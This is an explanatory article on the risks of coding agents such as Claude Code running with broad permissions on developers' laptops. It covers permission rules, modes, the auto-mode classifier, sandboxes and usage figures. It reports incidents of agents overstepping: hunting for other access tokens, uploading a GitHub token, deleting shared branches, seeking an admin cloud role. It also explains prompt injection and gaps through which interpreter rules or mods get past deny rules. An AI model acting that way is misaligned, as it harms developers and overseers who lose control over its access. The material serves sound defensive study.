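# Coding agents with broad permissions on developers' machines: the risks, and the pressure to adopt them

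## What a coding agent can do on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out a software task over many steps by calling tools, such as tools for editing files and running shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, for example to copy a file, install a package or delete a folder. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples of coding agents. A developer starts the agent in a project folder and describes a job in plain language, and the agent works until it decides the job is done.

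*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces coding tools from editors that completed a single word, through assistants that suggested whole functions, to agents that act. It sorts the ways of using such software into six levels, L0 to L5, according to what the software may do without permission. Up to L2, the software only proposes text, and a person decides whether to accept it. At L3, it runs commands, tests and package installs, and its reach extends from the repository (the folder with a project's code and history) to the developer's whole machine and any service connected to it. At L4, the person stops approving steps and looks only at the finished result. The levels describe how the software is used, so the same agent can work at L2 at one time and L4 at another.

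Moving from L3 to L4 largely means seeing fewer permission prompts, the questions an agent asks its user before it takes an action. Answering dozens of them is dull, and agents come with settings that reduce the number. The most drastic, a bypass mode, removes nearly all of them. Claude Code users start it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. Some developers use it on their everyday laptops anyway. One common explanation is fear of missing out (FOMO) on gains that others are making. The remaining questions are how dangerous broad permissions are and whether pressure to keep up leads people to grant them.

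### The loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. The program around it, often called the harness, lets it act on the developer's machine. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text or a request to call one of the tools. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it on the machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

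Anthropic describes a short session in its developer documentation. The user's only input is one line asking for a fix to the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file that handles logins. The model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests and receives the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file. It requests an edit to `auth.ts` and a second run of `npm test`, and this time all three tests pass. The model reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool request.

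*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI. The cycle needs very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small research agent Valente built, whose entire loop takes 18 lines.

Ark's model can only list, read and search files, run the project's tests and return a proposed change. It has no general tool for shell commands, yet it solved 8 of the 10 maintenance tasks that Valente set it. Ten tasks that Valente chose are weak evidence about everyday work, but they do show that the agent loop doesn't require access to everything. What an agent can do depends on the tools it is given, and commercial agents include a shell because a shell can do almost anything.

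All permission checks happen after the model requests an action and before the action runs. The harness may show the user a permission prompt, or it may find an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a second model) decides instead of the user whether each action may run. If an action is refused, the harness sends the refusal to the model in place of the tool's output, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

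A check of this kind is limited because a command doesn't always show what it will do. `npm test` looks harmless, but it runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under `test`, and the test code can do anything a program can do. Someone who approves the command is approving all of that code. The number of requests is also a problem. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. People who face that many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

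### What the account can reach

An operating system decides what a program may do largely based on whose account it runs under. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal runs under that developer's account, so by default the system treats a command the model requested exactly like one the developer typed. Anthropic writes in its guide to Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

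So the contents of the laptop matter a good deal more than the task. A working developer's machine typically holds something like this:

| On the machine | What a command under the developer's account can do with it |
|---|---|
| The current project, with work that exists nowhere else yet | Change or delete it |
| Other projects and personal files | Read, change or delete them |
| SSH keys, small files that open servers and code hosts without a password | Log in to those servers as the developer |
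| Cloud credentials, such as the file `~/.aws/credentials` | Create, alter or delete whatever the developer may manage in the cloud |
| `.env` files, where projects keep database passwords and service keys | Open the databases and use the services |
| Logins that command-line tools have saved | Push code or publish packages in the developer's name |
| A network connection, often with access to the company's internal systems | Reach those systems, or send any of the above elsewhere |

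Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result in plain-text files in the user's home folder. If a command's output ever included a password, the password is probably in those files.

An agent's blast radius is everything that could be damaged or disclosed if the agent erred or someone hijacked it. One can estimate it by checking what each item in the table gives access to. Project files and personal files give access to nothing else, so the worst case is that they are deleted or leaked, and a recent backup can restore deleted files. Credentials give access to systems beyond the laptop. If a cloud key carries administrator rights over a production system (the live one that customers use), the blast radius includes the customers' records. Suppose a student with one hobby project and an engineer who looks after a company's servers both ask for the same fix to `auth.ts`. The agent needs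 two files and one command in either case, but a stray command on the engineer's machine could take the company offline.

Some limits reduce the damage an agent can do. A key may allow only reading, or expire within the hour. An ordinary account can't overwrite the operating system without an administrator's password, and on Linux and macOS Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. That last rule protects the operating system, which anyone can reinstall, but not the irreplaceable files in the home folder, which the developer's own account controls completely.

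Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Mistakes in databases, deployments and other remote systems can do more damage, but Claude Code can't take snapshots of these systems, according to Anthropic's guide.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so whatever the agent reads leaves the laptop. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that isolating the agent doesn't change this.

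### Mistakes, overreach and hijacking

An agent with this much access can do harm for different reasons. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by cause and draws its examples from an internal incident log.

The simplest cause is that the agent is mistaken about what it is acting on. For example, it may treat a database its developer's colleagues share as a test copy, or treat someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) as its own. The action would have been fine if the agent had been right.

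The next cause is what Anthropic calls overeager behavior, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. One agent in the log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Such steps are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

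Mistakes and overreach can be hard to tell apart. In one case a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic classes an incident of this type as overeagerness but attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds much like a mistake. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An agent that first checks who else uses a database will avoid mistakes about whether it is shared, but checking doesn't help when the agent knows a credential was meant for another job and uses it anyway.

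An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may follow them as if its user had given them. This works because the agent's loop puts the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands into one stream of text, and, as Jha and colleagues explain, nothing in that stream enforces a separation between instructions and data. In the session with the failing tests, an attacker could have put a line addressed to the agent in a comment in the test file, or in an error message that an installed package prints. The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the agent, not access to the laptop. Filtering out such text is difficult because software projects are full of legitimate instructions, such as a line in a README file telling the reader to run an install command.

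The blast radius is the same for all these causes, because each ends in a tool call that the harness runs under the same account. But an agent that makes a mistake damages whatever it happens to be working on, which may be worth very little, while an attacker can go straight for the cloud key. Reducing the blast radius therefore helps against every cause, and most against hijacking. More careful models should make fewer mistakes, but they can still act on text that an attacker wrote.

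Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a cause, but wrote when it launched auto mode that it did not see this in practice.

### A laptop or a disposable machine

The same loop can also run away from the developer's machine. In what Anthropic calls a cloud session, Claude Code copies the project's repository to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from others) in a data centre, works on the copy there and pushes its changes to a separate branch for the developer to review. The French company Mistral offers something similar for its own agent. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, each session has its own machine, which cannot reach the developer's computer, and Mistral deletes the machine when the session ends.

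A machine like that lacks most of what the table above lists, including personal files, other projects and SSH keys. If the agent wipes its home folder, it destroys only a copy of the repository. In Anthropic's version, a separate server holds the developer's GitHub token outside the machine and issues narrower credentials for the repository, and the machine can connect only to a default list of addresses.

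An agent in a cloud session can do less damage than one on a developer's machine, but it can still push bad code, and it can leak anything it can read if the setup allows outgoing connections. It may also be able to read secrets stored in the project. When a developer on macOS or Linux uploads a local repository to a cloud session, Anthropic leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env` or `id_rsa`, but includes the committed versions of those files, where they exist. A password saved in the project's history is therefore uploaded too. Some tasks also need a live database or a paid service, and each key a developer adds for one gives the agent more access. Anthropic warns users not to add credentials to the settings of a cloud environment, because there is no dedicated store for secrets and anyone who uses the environment can read them.

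Developers run agents on their laptops because the access and tools the agent needs are already there. Anthropic notes in its comparison of the options that a local session uses the machine's own network. It also uses the developer's installed tools and working logins, so the agent can query the internal database because the developer can. The same access makes the agent's errors more harmful.

A sandbox is a compromise that lets the agent run on the developer's laptop with less access to it. The operating system or a container limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and the settings determine how strict those limits are. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox that Claude Code can put around shell commands. By default, it stops commands from writing outside the project folder but not from reading the rest of the computer, and Anthropic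 names SSH keys and AWS credentials among the files that stay readable. A hijacked agent could therefore still read the keys. Whether it could send them off the machine depends on the network limits, under which Claude Code asks the developer to approve each new address.

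## How permission settings and isolation work

A developer can limit a coding agent with permission settings, which control the actions it takes, or with isolation, which controls what those actions can reach. Claude Code supports both, and a developer can use either one alone.

### One command, from request to execution

Suppose the agent has fixed `auth.ts` and now wants to test the fix and share it. The model requests a single shell command, `npm test && git push`, which runs the tests and, if they pass, sends the code to the team's server. The session is in Manual mode, in which the user approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order in which Claude Code checks the request:

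1. Claude Code runs any hooks. A hook is a script that the developer or their employer has registered to inspect tool calls, and it can refuse the command outright.
2. It looks for a deny rule that matches the command. A match means refusal.
3. It looks for an ask rule. A match brings up a permission prompt, even if an allow rule also matches.
4. It applies the permission mode. Bypass mode approves nearly everything that gets this far. Manual mode passes the command on.
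5. It looks for an allow rule. A match lets the command run without a prompt.
6. If no step has settled the matter, it shows the user a permission prompt.

A rule consists of a tool name followed by a pattern in brackets. The shell tool is called Bash, so `Bash(git push *)` covers `git push` on its own or with more words after it. Claude Code splits a chained command such as `npm test && git push` at the `&&` and checks each part. If the developer's only rule allows `npm test`, Claude Code still prompts them about `git push`. If a rule denies `git push`, Claude Code refuses the whole line, so the tests don't run either.

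The prompt lets the user approve once, approve and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. It often also offers a switch to auto mode. Choosing not to be asked again about a shell command saves an allow rule in the project's settings, and Anthropic notes that the rule applies to every later session in that repository.

A deny rule always overrides an ask rule, and an ask rule always overrides an allow rule, however specific the rules are. A developer who denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers Amazon's cloud tool, can't make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, a harmless command that lists stored files. This order also applies across settings files, so a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. A company can push out managed settings that developers can't override.

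According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent uses a different order, checking deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. If a developer allows all `git` commands and adds an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code would ask before each push, while Docker's agent would push without asking. Someone who copies their rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent may lose a prompt they were counting on.

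Repositories can carry their own settings, which creates a risk when a developer downloads a stranger's project. Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the developer accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since those can only restrict the agent.

Claude Code supports mods, which are add-ons whose code takes part in its decisions. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise refuse. By default, it can do this only if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, as is true of many personal laptops.

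The deeper limitation is that a shell rule matches only the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do, as with `npm test`. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and warns that the rule isn't a security boundary around the program. The limitation matters most when the program can do anything.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

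The allow rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python code without asking. (The `:*` ending means the same as a space and a star.) A few lines of Python can delete a folder, read a key file, contact a server or start any other program on the machine. Claude Code would ask before running most of these steps as ordinary shell commands, but the rule covers all of them when they are written in Python.

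The rule `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that begin with `git log`, which displays a project's history. `Bash(python:*)` is much broader because it specifies only the program, and Python is general-purpose. Rules for Node and Ruby have the same problem, as do rules for tools that launch other programs. Anthropic gives the example of `devbox run`, which starts a command inside a prepared environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` with anything after it also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

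An interpreter rule can also undercut the developer's other rules. For example, a developer might deny `Read(./.env)` to keep the agent away from passwords. That rule covers Claude's own file tools and the common shell commands for reading files, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. If another rule in the settings file allows Python, the agent can still read the passwords.

People still write such rules because an agent may run dozens of slightly different scripts in an afternoon, and a rule for one exact command won't match the next. Anthropic observes in its engineering post that many users set up blanket rules for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls interpreter rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command.

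### The permission modes

A permission mode sets the baseline for a session, and rules adjust it. Claude Code currently has six modes:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files; shell commands that only read | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | The above, plus file edits and simple file commands, including deletion, inside the project | The user gets a prompt |
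| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier passes | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, file edits inside the project, and whatever the classifier passes | The classifier blocks them and the agent tries something else |
| Don't ask | The same as Manual, plus anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code refuses them without asking |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

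Accept-edits mode doesn't cover some sensitive files. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes the folder where Git stores a project's history, Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens. A change to one of these can affect what the machine does long after the session has ended.

### What bypass mode removes and what survives it

Bypass mode removes the permission prompts and the extra checks on protected paths. Allow rules have no effect in this mode, because it already approves everything they would approve. If a developer lists only the file-reading tool as allowed and then turns on bypass mode, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands, which the developer might not expect. Allow rules never restrict tools, so restricting one requires a deny rule.

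Hooks, deny rules and ask rules still work in bypass mode. A developer can therefore skip nearly every prompt and still forbid, for example, pushes to the shared server, though a text rule blocks only the commands it matches.

Claude Code also retains a safeguard against accidentally wiping the whole disk or the home folder. An allow rule can't approve using `rm` or `rmdir`, the standard commands for deleting files and folders, on critical paths. Anthropic's list of these paths includes the root of the file system, the folders directly beneath it, the home folder, the session's working folder and every folder that contains it.

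In a terminal session in bypass mode, such a command brings up a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code blocks the command and gives the agent alternative instructions. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind without prompting until the user sends another message. An unattended session can therefore keep working without deleting the files.

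The protection applies only to `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands. A folder of photographs inside the home directory doesn't count as a critical path unless the session is working in or below it. The check also doesn't protect remote databases. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn off this last prompt in bypass mode with a setting named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

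Anthropic has made it somewhat hard to enter bypass mode by accident. The first time, Claude Code prompts the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, though it saves the answer and doesn't prompt again. A session that started without bypass mode available can't switch to it later, and a project's settings can't turn it on. Employers can also block the mode.

In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, plan mode no longer enforces its restrictions. Claude still has instructions to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file, the edit goes through. The developer therefore relies on the model to follow those instructions, whereas in an ordinary session Claude Code would stop the edit.

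### Auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to remove most prompts without removing the review, which it hands to the classifier.

Claude Code still applies permission rules before the classifier, so a command covered by a narrow allow rule runs without a classifier check. For this reason, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules when a session enters auto mode, including blanket permission for the shell and wildcard rules for interpreters such as `Bash(python:*)`. It restores them when the session leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

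Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits to ordinary project files without a check, since the developer can inspect the edits later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands that can change something, requests to websites, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to a helper agent. Claude Code is more lenient about reading files outside the project. It asks the user the first time one of the file tools does this, and the user can allow or block all such reads from then on.

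#### What the classifier sees

The original design, described in Anthropic's engineering post, has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action at length before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Leaving out tool output prevents the classifier from reading an attacker's text hidden in a file or web page. Before the agent reads tool output, a separate scanner checks it for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any.

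A drawback of this design is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a name correctly or guessed it, because the classifier's input leaves out lookup results. For example, the agent might try to cancel a computing job called `abc123` when the user never mentioned that name. Anthropic accepted this drawback in exchange for better protection against injected text. In its tests, the classifier was also worse at spotting overeager behaviour when given the full conversation.

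#### What it blocks

By default the classifier trusts the project folder and the servers already configured for that repository. It treats everything else as external until someone adds it to a list of trusted systems. Anthropic's long list of blocked actions includes:

- downloading code from the internet and running it immediately
- sending sensitive data to an outside address
- deploying to production or changing a production database's structure
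- deleting files for good if they existed before the session began
- force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project
- disabling a test that guards a security feature
- starting another agent with its own permission checks turned off

The agent can do ordinary development work without interruption. It may install packages that the project already declares, fetch web pages, and use a password from a `.env` file to log in to the service that the password is for. It may also push to any ordinary branch of the repository, including main. Anthropic's earlier engineering post listed pushing directly to main among the blocked actions, so the default has become more permissive about this.

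In auto mode, the user can approve a blocked action in conversation, but the message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Telling Claude "you can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. Anthropic doesn't let users approve some actions this way, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

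Users can also set restrictions in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier will block pushes it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the conversation each time instead of saving the restriction as a rule. In long sessions, older messages are eventually summarised to save space, which can remove the restriction but not a deny rule.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. If no user is present, as in an automated run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

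Anthropic's accounts of its customers give some idea of how firms combine these settings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built his own version, a hook that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90 percent and referred anything sensitive to a person. Nuro's engineers now use auto mode with deny rules for the most dangerous commands. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer who works on cloud systems switches out of auto mode when he works on production and checks each call by hand. Anthropic chose to interview these customers, who are satisfied with the product, so their accounts are better evidence of how people set it up than of how safe it is.

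#### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview for the Team plan that was less risky than skipping permissions, but still recommended using it in an isolated environment. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, Anthropic (2026) made it available to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

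On 7 August Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode. It justified the change with tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, but Anthropic said it planned to change that within about a month.

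According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now starts in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, still start in Manual mode. So do automated runs with no user present, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless it was approved in advance. Administrators can choose a different default or disable auto mode.

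On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would turn on auto mode a week later in most Claude apps other than Claude Code for the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will receive an email before the change reaches their organisations. An Enterprise customer may therefore find auto mode already on in Claude Code but not yet in other Claude products.

OpenAI's Codex offers comparable choices. In a security evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Codex's Auto-review mode was the counterpart to auto mode, and its Full Access mode to bypass mode. Vendors use different names for these settings and change them often, so a developer who switches products has to check what each setting does and which one is the default.

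Jha and colleagues found that most defences in the research literature depend on a model's judgement, as auto mode does. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". If the classifier approves a harmful command, the command runs with whatever access the developer's account has, unless something else limits it.

### What isolation adds

In the earlier example of the Python rule, Claude Code can't predict from the text `python script.py` what the script will do, and neither a rule nor a prompt changes that. An operating system enforces limits while the script runs, so it doesn't need to predict what the script will do. If the script tries to write to a forbidden folder, the attempt fails. The limit also applies to any programs the script starts.

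The main ways of isolating an agent differ in how much they enclose:

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Set-up and lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands | Files outside the project, against changes; network addresses the developer hasn't approved | Most files on the disk remain readable by default; some of the agent's tools run outside it | Little on macOS, two packages on Linux; some programs fail inside it |
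| Sandbox around the whole of Claude Code | The same, for all the agent's tools | Every folder and address the developer opens | A list of permitted folders and addresses; the software is still a beta |
| Container | The laptop's files, except folders the developer mounts | Mounted folders, credentials passed in, any open network access | Container software and an environment with the project's tools |
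| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating-system kernel | Shared folders, credentials passed in, any open network access | A second system to install, update and log in from |
| Separate user account | Files that the developer's own account keeps private | Shared folders, the network, files that every account can read | A second set of tools and logins; a way to share the project |
| Narrowly scoped credentials | Remote systems and data that the task doesn't need | Everything on the laptop, and whatever the credential permits | Keys to create and replace; tasks fail when a key is too narrow |

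#### The sandbox for shell commands

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. When the sandbox is on with the auto-allow setting, sandboxed commands run without prompts, even in Manual mode. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so there is less need for the developer to approve each command. Some commands still need approval, including those that match an ask rule for a specific command.

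The network limits are meant to stop an agent from sending out a key it has read. Anthropic argues that a sandbox also needs file limits, because an agent that can alter any file can change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network. The default settings still leave most of the disk readable. A developer can close that gap by blocking access to the whole home folder except the current project. Developers can also list particular credential files and variables for Claude Code to hide from sandboxed commands.

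The boundary covers only shell commands. Claude's own file tools, hooks, and MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent extra tools) run outside it. Hooks and MCP servers on the laptop have the developer's full access, while the rest are subject to permission rules.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can request to retry it outside, because the sandbox breaks some legitimate programs. In Manual mode the user approves or denies the request, and in auto mode the classifier does. In bypass mode the retry runs without a prompt. A matching allow rule also approves the retry, so `Bash(python:*)` can let a Python command run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns these retries off.

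On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside the Linux environment that Windows can host. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox should change that setting so that Claude Code won't start without it.

Anthropic also offers the sandbox as a separate program that can enclose all of Claude Code, so that file tools, hooks and MCP servers have the same limits as shell commands. The developer has to list in advance the folders the session may write to and the addresses it may contact, including Anthropic's servers, which Claude Code can't work without.

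#### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives the agent what looks like its own computer, with its own files and installed programs. It doesn't include the laptop's personal files or SSH keys unless the developer adds them. But the agent needs the project, and developers usually provide it by mounting the project folder, which makes the same folder visible inside and outside the container. If the agent deletes everything it can find, the developer can rebuild the container's own files in minutes, but the project files also disappear from the laptop, along with an afternoon's work that wasn't saved elsewhere.

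Mounting the entire home folder would bring back most of the risk that the container was meant to remove. Passing in an administrator's cloud key would similarly expose the cloud account, because the cloud service accepts the key wherever it is used. Anthropic advises anyone running a container to review which folders are writable, which credentials the agent can reach and which network connections are open.

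The company publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every address not on an approved list. It considers a set-up like this suitable for running bypass mode unattended. A team still has to adapt the list and the installed tools to its own project, and add an entry to the list whenever the agent needs a new service.

Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program to break out into the developer's laptop. For this reason, Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation and recommends them where a company's security policy demands that degree of isolation. A separate kernel doesn't protect folders that the developer has chosen to share, or stop the agent from using an open connection to send out data it can read.

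Running the agent under a separate user account is an older and simpler way to isolate it. The agent can't open files that the developer's own account keeps private. The developer has to set up a shared folder for the project and install or log in to some tools again. An ordinary second account doesn't restrict network access, so it protects better against accidental deletion than against theft of data the agent can read.

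#### Credentials with less reach

None of these enclosures protects a remote database if the agent holds a key that can delete it. The key's own permissions have to be limited. An agent that only needs to look up records can use a login that can read one database but not change it. If the agent then misinterprets its task and tries to delete a table, the database rejects the command, regardless of the permission mode or the model's reasoning.

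Narrow credentials take effort to arrange, and the agent may try to set up broader ones. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch. According to Vorwerck, Gusto sends agents' MCP requests for some of its tools through an intermediate server that limits what they can do, so those limits apply before auto mode decides anything.

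#### Which settings need isolation

Anthropic accepts a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox that encloses the whole program as isolation for bypass mode. It considers the sandbox for shell commands insufficient on its own for fully unattended work in either bypass mode or auto mode. For auto mode in general, it describes isolation as an additional layer and no longer as a requirement. The launch announcement in March was more cautious and still recommended an isolated environment.

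Isolating an agent takes more work than changing its permission mode. Bypass mode takes one flag to turn on and needs no maintenance. Anthropic's engineering post describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

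## How developers set permissions in practice

Bypass mode is much easier to set up than isolation, so one would expect many developers to use it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which can see how people configure Claude Code. It published its main figures in August 2026, in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. The figures cover June, when new sessions still started with permission prompts unless the user chose otherwise.

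### Usage figures for June 2026

Anthropic gives five percentages, which don't all have the same denominator:

| Share | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Sessions that start in bypass mode |
| 62% | Users | People who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users | People who have written an allow rule for the shell by hand |
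| 5% | Unclear (see below) | People whose rule allows any shell command |
| 43% | Unclear (see below) | People with a rule for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)` |

The 25 percent is a share of sessions, so a developer who opens twenty bypass sessions a day counts as much as twenty developers who open one each. The share of developers who work this way could be well below a quarter, or above it. The figure also leaves out automated runs and sessions that start in another mode and switch later.

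The 62 percent figure is the easiest to misread because it counts both minor and drastic changes to permissions. It includes developers who once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test` and developers who haven't seen a prompt in months, so it is a poor measure of how many people use bypass mode.

The last two rows are ambiguous. Anthropic says that 49.5 percent of active command-line users have written a shell rule, then adds that "5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have interpreter rules". If those are shares of all active command-line users, 48 percent of them have a rule that lets the agent run almost anything, and only 1.5 percent have written only narrower rules. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24 percent of active command-line users have such a broad rule. Even the lower number is large, and because these users still see prompts about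 other commands, they may wrongly think Claude Code will ask before doing anything serious.

Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. If Anthropic means the 49.5 percent figure, the share would reach 100 percent of users within a year at that pace, so growth would have to slow.

The numbers support Anthropic's argument in the same article that prompts protect people less than they seem to and that a classifier should take over. That isn't a reason to disbelieve them, but nobody outside the company can check them. One customer's experience suggests how people end up in bypass mode. Anthropic says engineers at the payroll company Gusto were tired of prompts, which was pushing them towards skipping the checks entirely before the firm adopted auto mode.

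### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the August article, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's March engineering post. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise. Users may have been paying less attention, or Claude may have been requesting fewer things worth refusing.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, a higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

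That concession weakens the argument considerably. Suppose that 3 prompts in every 100 ask for something the developer shouldn't allow. A developer who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 97 percent of them, but so will one who reads nothing and refuses three in every 100 at random. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer is reading the prompts.

Several figures suggest that actions worth refusing are rare:

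- Anthropic ran its auto mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, and Anthropic treated that whole set as ordinary traffic.
- At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included a classifier block, so about nine sessions in ten contained nothing the classifier refused.
- In August, a monitor inside Anthropic blocked roughly one in 47,000 decisions by the company's research and engineering agents, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports.

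None of these figures measures the share of prompts that deserve a refusal. That share must be higher, because the counts of tool calls and decisions include actions that would never bring up a prompt, such as reading a project file. A classifier can also miss dangerous actions. Still, if dangerous requests are anywhere near this rare, even very careful users would approve nearly everything.

The 39 percent figure for plans is hard to compare with the prompt figure for a different reason. A developer can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, not that they should refuse more commands. Plans also come up once or twice in a task, while prompts can come up dozens of times, often when the developer is in the middle of something else.

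For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more. Participants said that in deciding whether to allow an action, they considered its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access and access to sensitive data. They also said that their scrutiny varied with trust and time pressure, and that they often didn't know what an agent was doing behind the scenes.

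Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. "Don't ask again" does more or less what they warn against, since it turns one click, possibly made when the developer was tired, into a lasting rule. The interviewees came largely through the researchers' professional contacts, and 13 of the 18 worked at large companies, so the study is better evidence of how developers reason than of how common that reasoning is.

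Judging whether people are careless requires knowing which requests they should have refused, so Anthropic later planted a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed records of how supervision varies with experience, and they don't quite fit the idea that prompts simply wear people down. If that were the whole explanation, the most experienced users should supervise least.

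The study looked at Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 percent. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so its classifier wasn't checking actions in the user's place.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

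Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

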